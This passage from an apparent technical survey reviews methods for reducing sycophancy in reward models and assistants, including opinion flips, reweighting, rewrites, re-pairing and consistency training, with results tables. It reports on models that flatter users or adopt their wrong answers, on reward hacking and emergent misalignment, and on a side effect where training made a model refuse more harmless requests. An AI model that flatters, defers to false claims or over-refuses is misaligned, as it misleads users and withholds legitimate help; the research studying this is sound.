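|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4% → 79.7% | 86.4% → 84.0% | 87.2% → 86.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% → 85.3% | 86.3% → 87.5% | 86.2% → 90.3% |
| 30% | 82.3% → 90.7% | 89.5% → 91.9% | 88.0% → 92.2% |

When the phrase usually appeared on the better response, the ordinary reward model learned to reward the phrase, and its accuracy fell 6.7 points once the phrase appeared on the worse responses. DIR lost only 1 point. DIR also usually had the highest accuracy of the three with the phrase added, and Li and colleagues conclude from results like these that it is the most robust.

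A reward model can achieve high accuracy on this test by penalising the phrase instead of ignoring it, because the test adds the phrase only to the worse responses. A test with only mistaken users similarly favours a reward model that penalises agreement. A reward model that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy with or without the added phrase. In the middle row, where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses and so predicted nothing, adding it to the rejected responses raised DIR's accuracy by 4.1 points, so the reward model had apparently learned to penalise it. The ordinary reward model's accuracy changed by only 1 point in that row.

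The experiment again concerns a phrase in the response. Li and colleagues inserted the phrase artificially, so in many conversations the user had presumably made no claim for the assistant to confirm. They measured only the reward models and did not report training an assistant against them, although they reported doing so in their work on response length.

To use DIR for stated opinions, a developer would label which response in each pair agrees with the user and have the classifier predict that label. This doesn't require flipped prompts, but balanced flips would still help because they ensure that agreeing and disagreeing responses win equally often, which gives the classifier enough examples of both.

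### Giving less weight to sensitive examples

A reward model can also be trained on the original preferences alone, with edited copies used only to identify which examples to trust less. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for features such as formatting, length and tone. Before training, it uses fixed rules to create up to six edited versions of each preferred response, for example by removing bullet points or replacing flattering phrases with neutral ones. The prompt and the rejected response stay the same.

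During training, the current reward model scores the edited versions. Let $\bar\Delta_i$ be the average absolute change in the margin of example $i$, and let $F_i$ be the share of edits that put the rejected response ahead. The example's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$w_i=\max\big(0.1,\;1-\bar\Delta_i-\mu F_i\big),$$

where $\mu$ sets how much a reversed preference counts. An example whose margin doesn't move under the edits keeps its full weight. One whose margin moves by 0.9 points or more gets the minimum of 0.1, which keeps it in the data. The first 5% of training uses ordinary weights, because the reward model's early scores are too noisy to be informative.

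Liu and colleagues trained reward models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content regardless of style, overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 74.2% for the larger. The gains were largest on the hardest part of the benchmark, at 8.7 and 4.6 points. The training overhead was about 12%.

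Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers updated the weights more often. Weights computed only once, before training, gave 66.4% with the smaller model, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. Before training, a reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights are supposed to counter. Similarly, the filter described in the previous section, which removes questions the reward model cannot judge, may discard the wrong questions if a developer runs it on an untrained reward model.

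One of their additional experiments tested augmentation by adding a Bradley–Terry loss on the edited pairs to the reweighted training, so that the reward model learned from the edits as well. Average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% with a small amount of this extra loss and to 73.8% with a larger amount. Both figures are still above the 71.9% from ordinary training, and the differences are small.

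This does not contradict the improvement Wu and colleagues found from augmentation. Their augmented reward model was more stable when inputs changed, but less accurate than the ordinary one on all four categories of the unaltered benchmark. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy in this comparison, so they may have observed the same loss of accuracy. Their edits can also remove something useful from the preferred response, such as helpful formatting, which makes the label on the edited pair less reliable. An opinion flip with an answer key avoids this problem because the preferred answer is correct in both copies.

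DynaCF's edits never change the user's opinion, and reweighting might do little about a uniform bias towards agreement. In the earlier example with $a=1.30$ and $b=0.90$, flipping the opinion changes every margin by $2b$, or 1.79 points. Every pair with a stated opinion would therefore get the same minimum weight of 0.1. If the data contained only such pairs, this equal weighting would leave the best-fitting $b$ at 0.90. Reweighting can help only if some examples are less sensitive to the opinion than others, so that the reward model learns mainly from those examples.

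### The nearest studies to training on flipped opinions

Several studies use parts of this method. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter assistant sums of two single-digit numbers together with a user's proposed answer, which was correct half the time and off by up to 3 otherwise. Opinion flips are meant to provide this kind of balance, but the reward came from a formula that used the correct sum, so there was no reward model that could learn to favour agreement. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) modified exam questions to include a user's preference for a wrong answer, and trained the assistant rather than a reward model. *SWAY* also studies assistants.

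*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) edits the input to a reward model for the opposite purpose, to check that its verdict changes. It studies personalised reward models, which should learn a user's tastes from their past choices. The researchers reversed the preferences in the user's history, left the responses unchanged, and kept only cases in which every user consistent with the new history would prefer the other response. A higher rate of changed verdicts therefore counts as a better result. On a factual question, such as what Australia's capital is, a reward model should not change its verdict to suit the user's opinion. A developer who wants one reward model to adapt to users' tastes but ignore their opinions about facts would have to train it on both kinds of example, and change the labels only when the tastes change.

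The most direct evidence about stated opinions comes from finished reward models. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, described earlier, three of the five models came from the same Skywork training pipeline but were built on different language models. On questions that each had answered correctly without a suggestion, the models preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base, 31% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama base and 43% with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen base. Sycophancy thus varied considerably under the same training recipe. An experiment that trains on flipped opinions would need to compare its result with an ordinary reward model built on the same base, because a difference between base models could otherwise look like an effect of the flips.

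Fein and colleagues tried the correction mentioned earlier, deleting a single direction from the reward model's activations, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Each model had already ranked the correct answer first without any suggestion, so if the edit had removed only the weight on agreement, that answer should have stayed first when the user suggested it. The deletion must have damaged the reward model's judgement of correctness or made it penalise agreement. Training on flipped opinions might separate agreement from correctness better, because it gives the reward model examples in which the correct answer contradicts the user's opinion.

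## Rewriting the response instead of the user's opinion

A developer can also build counterfactual pairs by editing the assistant's response and leaving the user's message unchanged. In a *response rewrite*, a language model makes a response more flattering or agreeable, and the developer uses the result to test or train a reward model. Unlike opinion flips, response rewrites have been used in a published experiment to train reward models to reduce sycophancy.

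### What a flattering rewrite can teach

Suppose a user suggests that Australia's capital is Sydney. A response earns $a$ points if it is correct, $b$ points if it agrees with the user, and $f$ points if it uses flattering language.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| "The capital is Canberra." | $a$ |
| "What a thoughtful question! The capital is Canberra." | $a+f$ |
| "The capital is Sydney." | $b$ |

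The two Canberra responses differ only by $f$. When a reward model is trained on that pair, $a$ and $b$ cancel, so it can learn not to reward praise but cannot learn that the answer shouldn't depend on the user's opinion. With $a=1$, $b=1.5$ and $f=0$, "Sydney" still scores half a point higher than both Canberra responses. Opinion flips with plainly worded responses have the opposite limitation, because they act on $b$ but not $f$.

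In practice, a language model trying to make "Canberra" more agreeable to this user may add praise, soften the correction or switch the answer to Sydney. Switching the answer can also make a label wrong. If the user correctly suggests Canberra and the developer makes an incorrect response more agreeable, the rewrite may say Canberra. Marking it as rejected would then teach the reward model to penalise a correct answer.

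The effect also depends on which response in the pair contains the flattery. Suppose the preferred response is better by 1 point for other reasons. If only rejected responses flatter, the margin is $1-f$, and the loss falls from 0.31 at $f=0$ to 0.05 at $f=-2$. As with training only on mistaken users, the reward model learns to penalize flattery instead of ignoring it. If preferred responses flatter as often as rejected ones, the average loss is lowest at $f=0$ and rises to 0.68 at $f=-2$. A developer can also label a response and its flattering rewrite as a tie, which trains the reward model to score them equally.

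*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses a more complete set of pairs for response length. Some pairs express the same content at different lengths. In others, the responses differ in content, such as factual accuracy, but fall in the same length range (out of five), so a preference between them has to come from the content. Kim and colleagues report less length bias in the reward model and more concise responses from the policy. For flattery, the equivalent of the same-length pairs would be a correct and an incorrect response that praise the user equally.

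### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

Even a careful rewrite usually changes more than the developer asked for. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with film reviews and a feature that should not affect the reward, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite every review, changing only this feature.

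One review started with a vowel, had typos in 30% of its words, and received a reward of −7.6. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite it to start with a consonant, but GPT-4o also fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite wrongly suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again. This version kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

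To apply this to flattery, a developer starts with a plain response $y$, has a language model add flattery to get $y^{+}$, and then has it remove the flattery from $y^{+}$ to get $y^{-}$. If the unintended changes in the two rewrites are worth $e_{+}$ and $e_{-}$ points relative to the original, then

$$r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y)=f+e_{+},\qquad r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})=f+e_{+}-e_{-}.$$

The side effects cancel on average if $e_{+}$ and $e_{-}$ have the same mean. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased under two assumptions: the side effects have the same distribution whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature under study, and they add to the reward without interacting with that feature. Flattery could violate the first assumption. If a language model softens a correction whenever it adds praise and makes it firm again whenever it removes praise, the estimate will include the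 effect of softening.

Reber and colleagues measured the effects of sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness on public reward models, but not sycophancy. Comparing the average rewards of long and short responses gave a much larger length effect than RATE did, so part of the apparent length bias came from other differences between the responses.

### How often models and people choose the flattering version

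*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to study sycophancy, length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. For sycophancy, the researchers generated 100 queries in which the user expresses an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to be more agreeable, and then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable language. The researchers compared the two rewrites.

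They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three language models acting as judges. Three paid raters also compared each pair, and the majority decided the human preference. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the flattering version's score minus the plain version's score for pair $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most raters preferred the flattering version and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

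$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\big|.$$

Skew is how often a model chooses the flattering version, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

The judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. This can happen because a model and a group of people can choose flattery equally often but in different pairs. If people split evenly, a model that chose without reading the responses would disagree with them on about 50% of pairs, no matter how often it chose flattery, so the reward models did only modestly better than chance.

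A reward model may not be able to match the human labels much better than this. After excluding ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues had 85 pairs left. Average agreement among the raters was 74.1%, counting a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three raters who each flipped a coin would average 75%. People may differ in how much they like flattery, or the two versions may have been too similar to tell apart, since the prompt told GPT-4o not to overdo the flattery. Either way, the majority vote on a single pair is a weak standard for judging a reward model.

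The pairs also mix tone with content. The rewriting prompt allowed GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective, so some rewrites may side with the user as well as sound warmer. Questions about modern art have no answer key, so the experiment cannot test whether a model prefers a false answer. In Fein and colleagues' tests, Skywork reward models sometimes preferred a user's wrong suggestion. A reward model can therefore give flattering language no extra reward, or even penalize it, and still favour the user's answer.

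### Training on the rewrites, and overcorrection

Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork preference pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response and left the preferred response unchanged. They then fine-tuned the four already trained reward models on the new pairs. For sycophancy, they used 500 pairs, with no ordinary preference data mixed in.

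Averaged over all five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, though results differed widely between features. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
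| jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| list formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

All of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, while results on the other three features combined got slightly worse. For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this rise to overcorrection, since the reward models already chose flattering responses less often than people did and the training lowered that rate further.

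This explanation is plausible because flattery appeared only in rejected responses, so training on these pairs favors an ever larger penalty for it. But the intervals for the rise in miscalibration and the fall in skew (−22.8 to 6.9) both include zero. The experiment is too small to show whether the training made the reward models worse, improved them a little or had no effect.

Other features of the design could have limited the benefit. The test pairs went through two rewrites but the training pairs only one, so in training, any side effects of GPT-4o's editing appeared only in rejected responses. A reward model could have learned to give lower scores to text that GPT-4o had edited. The training prompts came from a general collection, and presumably many contained no opinion. If so, the rewrites would have taught the reward models about praise, while every test query contained an opinion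 to agree with.

A developer could remove the one-sidedness by adding pairs in which only the preferred response flatters, and by rewriting both responses the same number of times. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not try this or train an assistant against their reward models.

### Whether human preference is the right target

Bharadwaj and colleagues say that an ideal reward model would never disagree with the human majority and would choose flattering responses about as often as people do. This has some appeal for tone, since people may find a warm response more helpful than a curt one, and a reward model that penalised every friendly remark could make an assistant unpleasant to use.

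However, a reward model that matches people's preferences will reward flattery if people like it. If people chose the flattering version of an otherwise identical response 80% of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model would need $f=\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ to match them. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the reward model would ignore the user's opinion but still score a flattering, wrong "Sydney" 0.39 points above a plain "Canberra". The risk is larger for developers who use language models to label preferences, since matching judges that choose flattery 75–85% of the time requires an $f$ between 1.1 and 1.7.

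The target also depends on whom the developer asks. The raters here judged replies to opinions attributed to someone else, and people may enjoy praise for their own views more than praise for a stranger's. This would fit Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves.

A developer can judge factual answers by an answer key instead of people's preferences, but when flattering language leaves the answer unchanged, the developer has to choose between matching people's preferences and giving flattery no weight. The choice makes little difference in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data. People picked the flattering version about half the time, and a reward model that gave flattery no weight ($f=0$) would do the same, since only chance differences would separate the two responses. Reward models that pick the flattering version less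 often neither match people's preferences nor ignore flattery.

### Re-pairing responses across prompts

A reward model can learn many biases besides a preference for flattery, and a developer may not know all of them in advance. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) presents a way to reduce such biases without identifying them first. It separates how well a response answers its prompt from *artifacts*, which are features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase.

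Each prompt keeps its own two responses and is also given four borrowed ones, two from each of two other conversations chosen at random. Each of the prompt's own responses is labeled better than each borrowed one, which gives eight new pairs. Any two borrowed responses are labeled a tie because neither answers the prompt, which gives six more pairs. This labeling assumes that even the originally rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt.

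The re-pairing balances the artifacts between winners and losers. Suppose 30% of preferred responses and 10% of rejected ones open with "Great question!" In the eight new pairs, each side is half originally preferred and half originally rejected responses, so the phrase appears in 20% of both winners and losers. It no longer predicts the label in these pairs, but it still does in the original pairs, which remain in the training data.

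The method produces 14 new examples for every original one, and many are too easy to teach anything. Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new examples and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. The final dataset had 2.4 million examples, up from 700,000.

Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose on hard chat (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%) but fell on reasoning (94.6% to 90.6%). An assistant trained with DPO on the new reward model's choices won 52.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 after adjustment for length, up from 33.5% with the ordinary reward model. With best-of-64 sampling, the average length of the selected responses fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770.

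The researchers also deliberately added an artifact, putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred training responses. They then added the phrase to some candidates in best-of-N sampling. The reward model trained on re-paired data selected those candidates less often than the ordinary reward model did. This suggests that re-pairing could also reduce the reward for stock flattery, which, like this phrase, can open a response to almost any prompt.

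Agreement with the user's opinion differs because it depends on the prompt. "The capital is Sydney" agrees with a user who suggests Sydney and contradicts one who suggests Canberra. When it is paired with a question about film, it does neither. The new pairs therefore contain almost no information about agreement. In the scheme used by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, agreement counts as a prompt-dependent feature, which the method is meant to preserve. A reward model might even learn to recognise on-topic responses partly by how closely they echo the user's words, though nobody has tested this. The main experiments concern length, the inserted phrase and general quality, and the paper mentions sycophancy only as a known way of exploiting reward models.

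### Pairs that change quality and pairs that should tie

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Crome, a method that adds training pairs to teach the reward model what to value as well as what to ignore. Crome first has a language model list the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then makes *causal augmentations* by rewriting a response to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and marks the better version as preferred.

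Crome's *neutral augmentations* resemble the ties in RRM. The developer takes two responses, which may include rewritten ones, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards, the loss for the tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest when the rewards are equal. (The complete loss printed in the paper has a minus sign in front of this term, which would push the rewards apart, so it is probably a misprint.) If two responses to an unrelated question differ only in flattery, then $\Delta=f$, and the slope of the loss at $f=1$ is 0.23. As with the margin penalty, that slope doesn't shrink as the reward model gets better at judging correctness.

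The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with the researchers' own version of RRM. All three reward models use the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and start from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They take both responses as input and predict which is better, instead of scoring each one separately.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
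| reWordBench accuracy (altered inputs) | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy when the correct response is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| Length-adjusted win rate of an assistant trained with DPO | 52.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |

Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench was smaller, at 85.5% to 83.5%, for reward models that score each response separately, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Extra data alone does not explain the advantage, because RRM's RewardBench accuracy was still about 82.6% when it was given 50% more examples to match the cost of Crome's rewrites.

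It is less clear how much the neutral pairs contribute. In a separate comparison of variants, Crome with causal augmentations alone beat RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench, and adding ties on unrelated questions raised the lead to 5.4. On reWordBench, which tests robustness more directly, the same addition reduced the lead from 9.2 points to 8.1. Ties between a response and a version rewritten to match the preferred response's content gave a larger lead there, of 12.5 points. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that leaving out ties lowered their length-adjusted win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7%.

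Srivastava and colleagues likewise discuss sycophancy as an example of a misleading feature, but their main experiments measure general robustness. The results on short correct responses show that Crome can weaken a bias its training pairs don't specifically target, but length, like stock praise, can be judged from the response alone, without knowing the user's opinion.

Accuracy rewrites could affect agreement with the user more directly. If a user suggests Sydney and the rejected response accepts this, improving its accuracy changes the answer to Canberra. The improved response is then preferred although it contradicts the user, which raises $a-b$. When the user is right, the improved response agrees with the user, and preferring it raises $a+b$. Crome does not control how often each case occurs, so its effect on $b$ depends on how often users in the original data are right. A developer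 could balance the two cases by flipping the user's opinion and attaching the same accuracy rewrites to both versions of the prompt.

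## Using the pairs on the assistant itself, and sycophancy from other sources

A developer can also use prompt pairs to train the assistant itself, leaving the reward model unchanged. In *consistency training*, the assistant first answers a question in which the user states no opinion. The developer then adds an opinion to the question and trains the assistant to give the same answer. This directly trains away the difference between the assistant's answers with and without the opinion. If the assistant started out sycophantic, an invariant reward would only reduce that difference.

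### Training the assistant to repeat its own answer

Chua and colleagues introduced *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which trains on the words of the answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested BCT alongside their version, *activation consistency training* (ACT), which trains on the network's internal activations.

For BCT, the developer asks the assistant for the capital of Australia and saves the reply. The developer then adds "I think it's Sydney" to the prompt and fine-tunes the assistant to produce the saved reply. Write $x_0$ for the question alone and $x_z$ for the question with opinion $z$. The loss is

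$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x_0)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x_z)\big].$$

The consistency training loss is lowest when the trained assistant answers $x_z$ with the same probabilities as the original assistant answered $x_0$. In the earlier example, the assistant says "Canberra" 90% of the time when the user states no opinion and 30% of the time when the user suggests Sydney. Perfect consistency training would raise the 30% to 90%, whereas an invariant reward with a margin of 1 would raise it only to 54% at $\beta=1$. Optimising against that reward after consistency training would give 96% in both situations.

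ACT compares activations instead of words. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). ACT trains the assistant to keep these numbers close to what they were without the opinion:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_z)-h_{\text{base},t,l}(x_0)\big\|^2,$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the list for token $t$ after layer $l$. The comparison covers only the stretch of text with which both prompts end. If the opinion comes first, that stretch is the whole question. Matching every token made training unstable.

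A preliminary experiment suggested that matching activations could work. While the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model processed a prompt containing a wrong suggestion, the researchers overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting only one layer gave 65%.

### Results for Gemma and Gemini

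Irpan and colleagues trained four of Google's open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's reasoning mode switched off. Every training prompt contained a multiple-choice question and the user's preference for a wrong answer. They tested the models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with wrong suggestions added.

One baseline used DPO, with the assistant's answer to the plain question as the preferred response and its answer to the prompt with the suggestion as the rejected one. The other fine-tuned the assistant on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

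| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

BCT and ACT improved the Gemma models by similar amounts, but only BCT clearly improved Gemini. They seem to work differently, because BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini much more sycophantic, possibly because Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so many of its preference pairs may have contrasted two answers that agreed with the user equally.

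None of the scores could reach 100%, because a model sometimes picks the user's wrong answer by mistake, not because the user suggested it. The smallest Gemma gets 39% of plain MMLU questions wrong. If the user suggested one of the three wrong options at random, this model would choose that option about 13% of the time even without the suggestion, so it would score about 87% if it ignored the user completely. The corresponding maximum for Gemini is about 97%. BCT closed roughly 30 to 45% of the gap between a model's earlier score and its maximum, depending on the model.

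Side effects on plain MMLU questions were small. BCT changed accuracy by −1.2 to +1.8 points, and ACT by −2.5 to +1.9. Training on the older model's answers cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, which is a good reason to have the assistant generate its own targets. The researchers also used BCT against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests, and the side effects were larger. On one benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share Gemini answered fell from 98% to 73%.

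The users in this test were always mistaken, so it could not expose an assistant that had learned to contradict users. Plain MMLU questions could not expose this either, because they contain no suggestions. A developer could guard against the problem by also training and testing on prompts in which the user suggests the answer the assistant would have given anyway.

### Copying an answer instead of looking it up

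The pairs for a reward model need an answer key, whereas consistency training needs only the assistant's own reply. Irpan and colleagues note that consistency training also applies to questions the assistant gets wrong, unlike the method of Wei and colleagues, which filters those questions out.

The drawback is that the assistant learns to repeat its mistakes. If it answers "Canberra" only 60% of the time when the user states no opinion, consistency training can raise its accuracy with mistaken users to at most 60%. A reward model trained with an answer key would favour "Canberra" whether or not the user states an opinion, and at a margin of 1 and $\beta=1$ it would raise the 60% to 80%. Consistency training also doesn't remove sycophancy already present in the reply to the clean prompt. If the supposedly neutral question is slanted, as when a user asks why experts lie about climate change,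 the saved reply may already side with the user.

The developer still has to judge which part of the prompt is irrelevant and whether the assistant behaves acceptably without it. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method can otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

### When consistency training increased sycophancy

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) report that this can happen with sycophancy. They trained open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. The faults were sycophancy, *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), *emergent misalignment* (broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples, here risky financial advice) and reliance on a misleading word in restaurant reviews.

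About 20 problems on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers were enough to make the models sycophantic. In each, the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Afterwards, the models accepted wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average. The table shows how BCT and ACT affected each fault, with 20 runs per entry.

| Fault | ACT: runs in which the fault decreased | ACT: mean change (points) | BCT: runs in which the fault decreased | BCT: mean change (points) |
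|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward hacking | 100% | −55.2 | 95% | −48.5 |
| emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 |
| misleading word | 30% | +9.5 | 70% | −13.2 |
| sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 | 35% | +10.0 |

The increase in sycophancy under ACT is very unlikely to be due to chance. For BCT, 7 decreases in 20 runs could easily occur even if the training did not consistently raise or lower sycophancy.

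The other five methods also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, but they did not make the assistant's answers consistent across user opinions. They use only the model's answers to one question, for example by training on its most confident answer. If a model has learned to confirm what users say, that answer may well agree with the user. Training on the model's single most likely answer, without comparing candidates, reduced sycophancy by only 0.7 points.

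Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary assistants, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts would often be sycophantic too, and training would teach the models to copy them. Results for Llama 3.1 8B give some support to the idea that the starting model matters. With the five other methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in versions made from the pretrained model and fell by 0.2 points in versions made from the instruction-tuned model.

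However, the explanation fits poorly with the example that Africa and Mani give for BCT and ACT. In the clean prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the other prompt, the user claims that it is 14, gives a faulty reason and asks whether this is right. The clean prompt contains no claim for the model to agree with, so the model could answer it wrongly only by miscalculating.

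Another possible explanation is that the training damaged the models. After ACT and BCT, they averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can no longer calculate a common divisor cannot correct a user who gets one wrong, and it may be too weak to exploit flaws in scoring. The other five methods averaged about 52%. However, a second breakdown of the same runs, by model, gives averages between 25% and 42%, so all of these figures are uncertain.

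The two studies' prompt pairs also differ in how much identical text they give ACT to compare. Irpan and colleagues added a suggestion to an otherwise unchanged question, which left a long stretch of identical text. Africa and Mani's two prompts are worded differently almost throughout. Either ACT had very little text to compare, or it forced the activations for unrelated words together, which could itself damage a model.

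The two papers therefore do not directly contradict each other, because they used different starting models and paired the prompts differently. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could give Africa and Mani's sycophantic models unchanged questions with suggestions added, and check how accurate those models are when the user claims nothing. Until then, a developer should at least check the saved answers before training on them.

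### Sycophancy before preference training

Consistency training would matter more if most sycophancy didn't come from the reward. The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on three model families whose developers have published a checkpoint after each stage of training: pretraining on general text, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on example conversations, and preference training with DPO or a variant of it.

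They used three tests. In the first, a language model objected to the assistant's correct answers to mathematical or medical questions, and the score was how often the assistant switched to a wrong answer. The second measured how often the assistant took the user's side on contested questions with two options. In the third, a judge checked replies to personal problems for unearned validation, evasive advice and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after pretraining, SFT and preference training.

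| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to correct answers | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Contested opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Personal advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. SFT raised it much more on opinions and personal advice. For OLMo 3, the largest later increase on opinions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning meant to reward verifiably correct answers.

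Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that makes the model more or less sycophantic, and measured how strongly each dataset activates that direction. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. They describe this as suggestive rather than proof that those datasets caused the behaviour.

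Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that two behaviours with different origins explain the conflicting reports. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, and the other is abandoning an answer when the user objects. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on four multiple-choice datasets.

For claims that come with the question, they measured both whether a suggestion changes the model's answer and how much it changes the model's probabilities. Suppose a model's log-odds favour "Canberra" over "Sydney" by 1.5, and a suggestion shifts them by 2 towards "Sydney", so the answer changes. If post-training raises the initial lead to 3 and the suggestion still shifts it by 2, the answer stays the same, although the user's opinion has as much influence as before. A test that counts only changed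 answers would record this as a reduction in sycophancy.

Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim influenced it more than one from an unreliable source. Post-training made the models defer less but didn't change the order of the sources by influence. When the user only expressed doubt, however, pretrained models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained checkpoint abandoned them more often than its pretrained version did, even at the same level of initial certainty.

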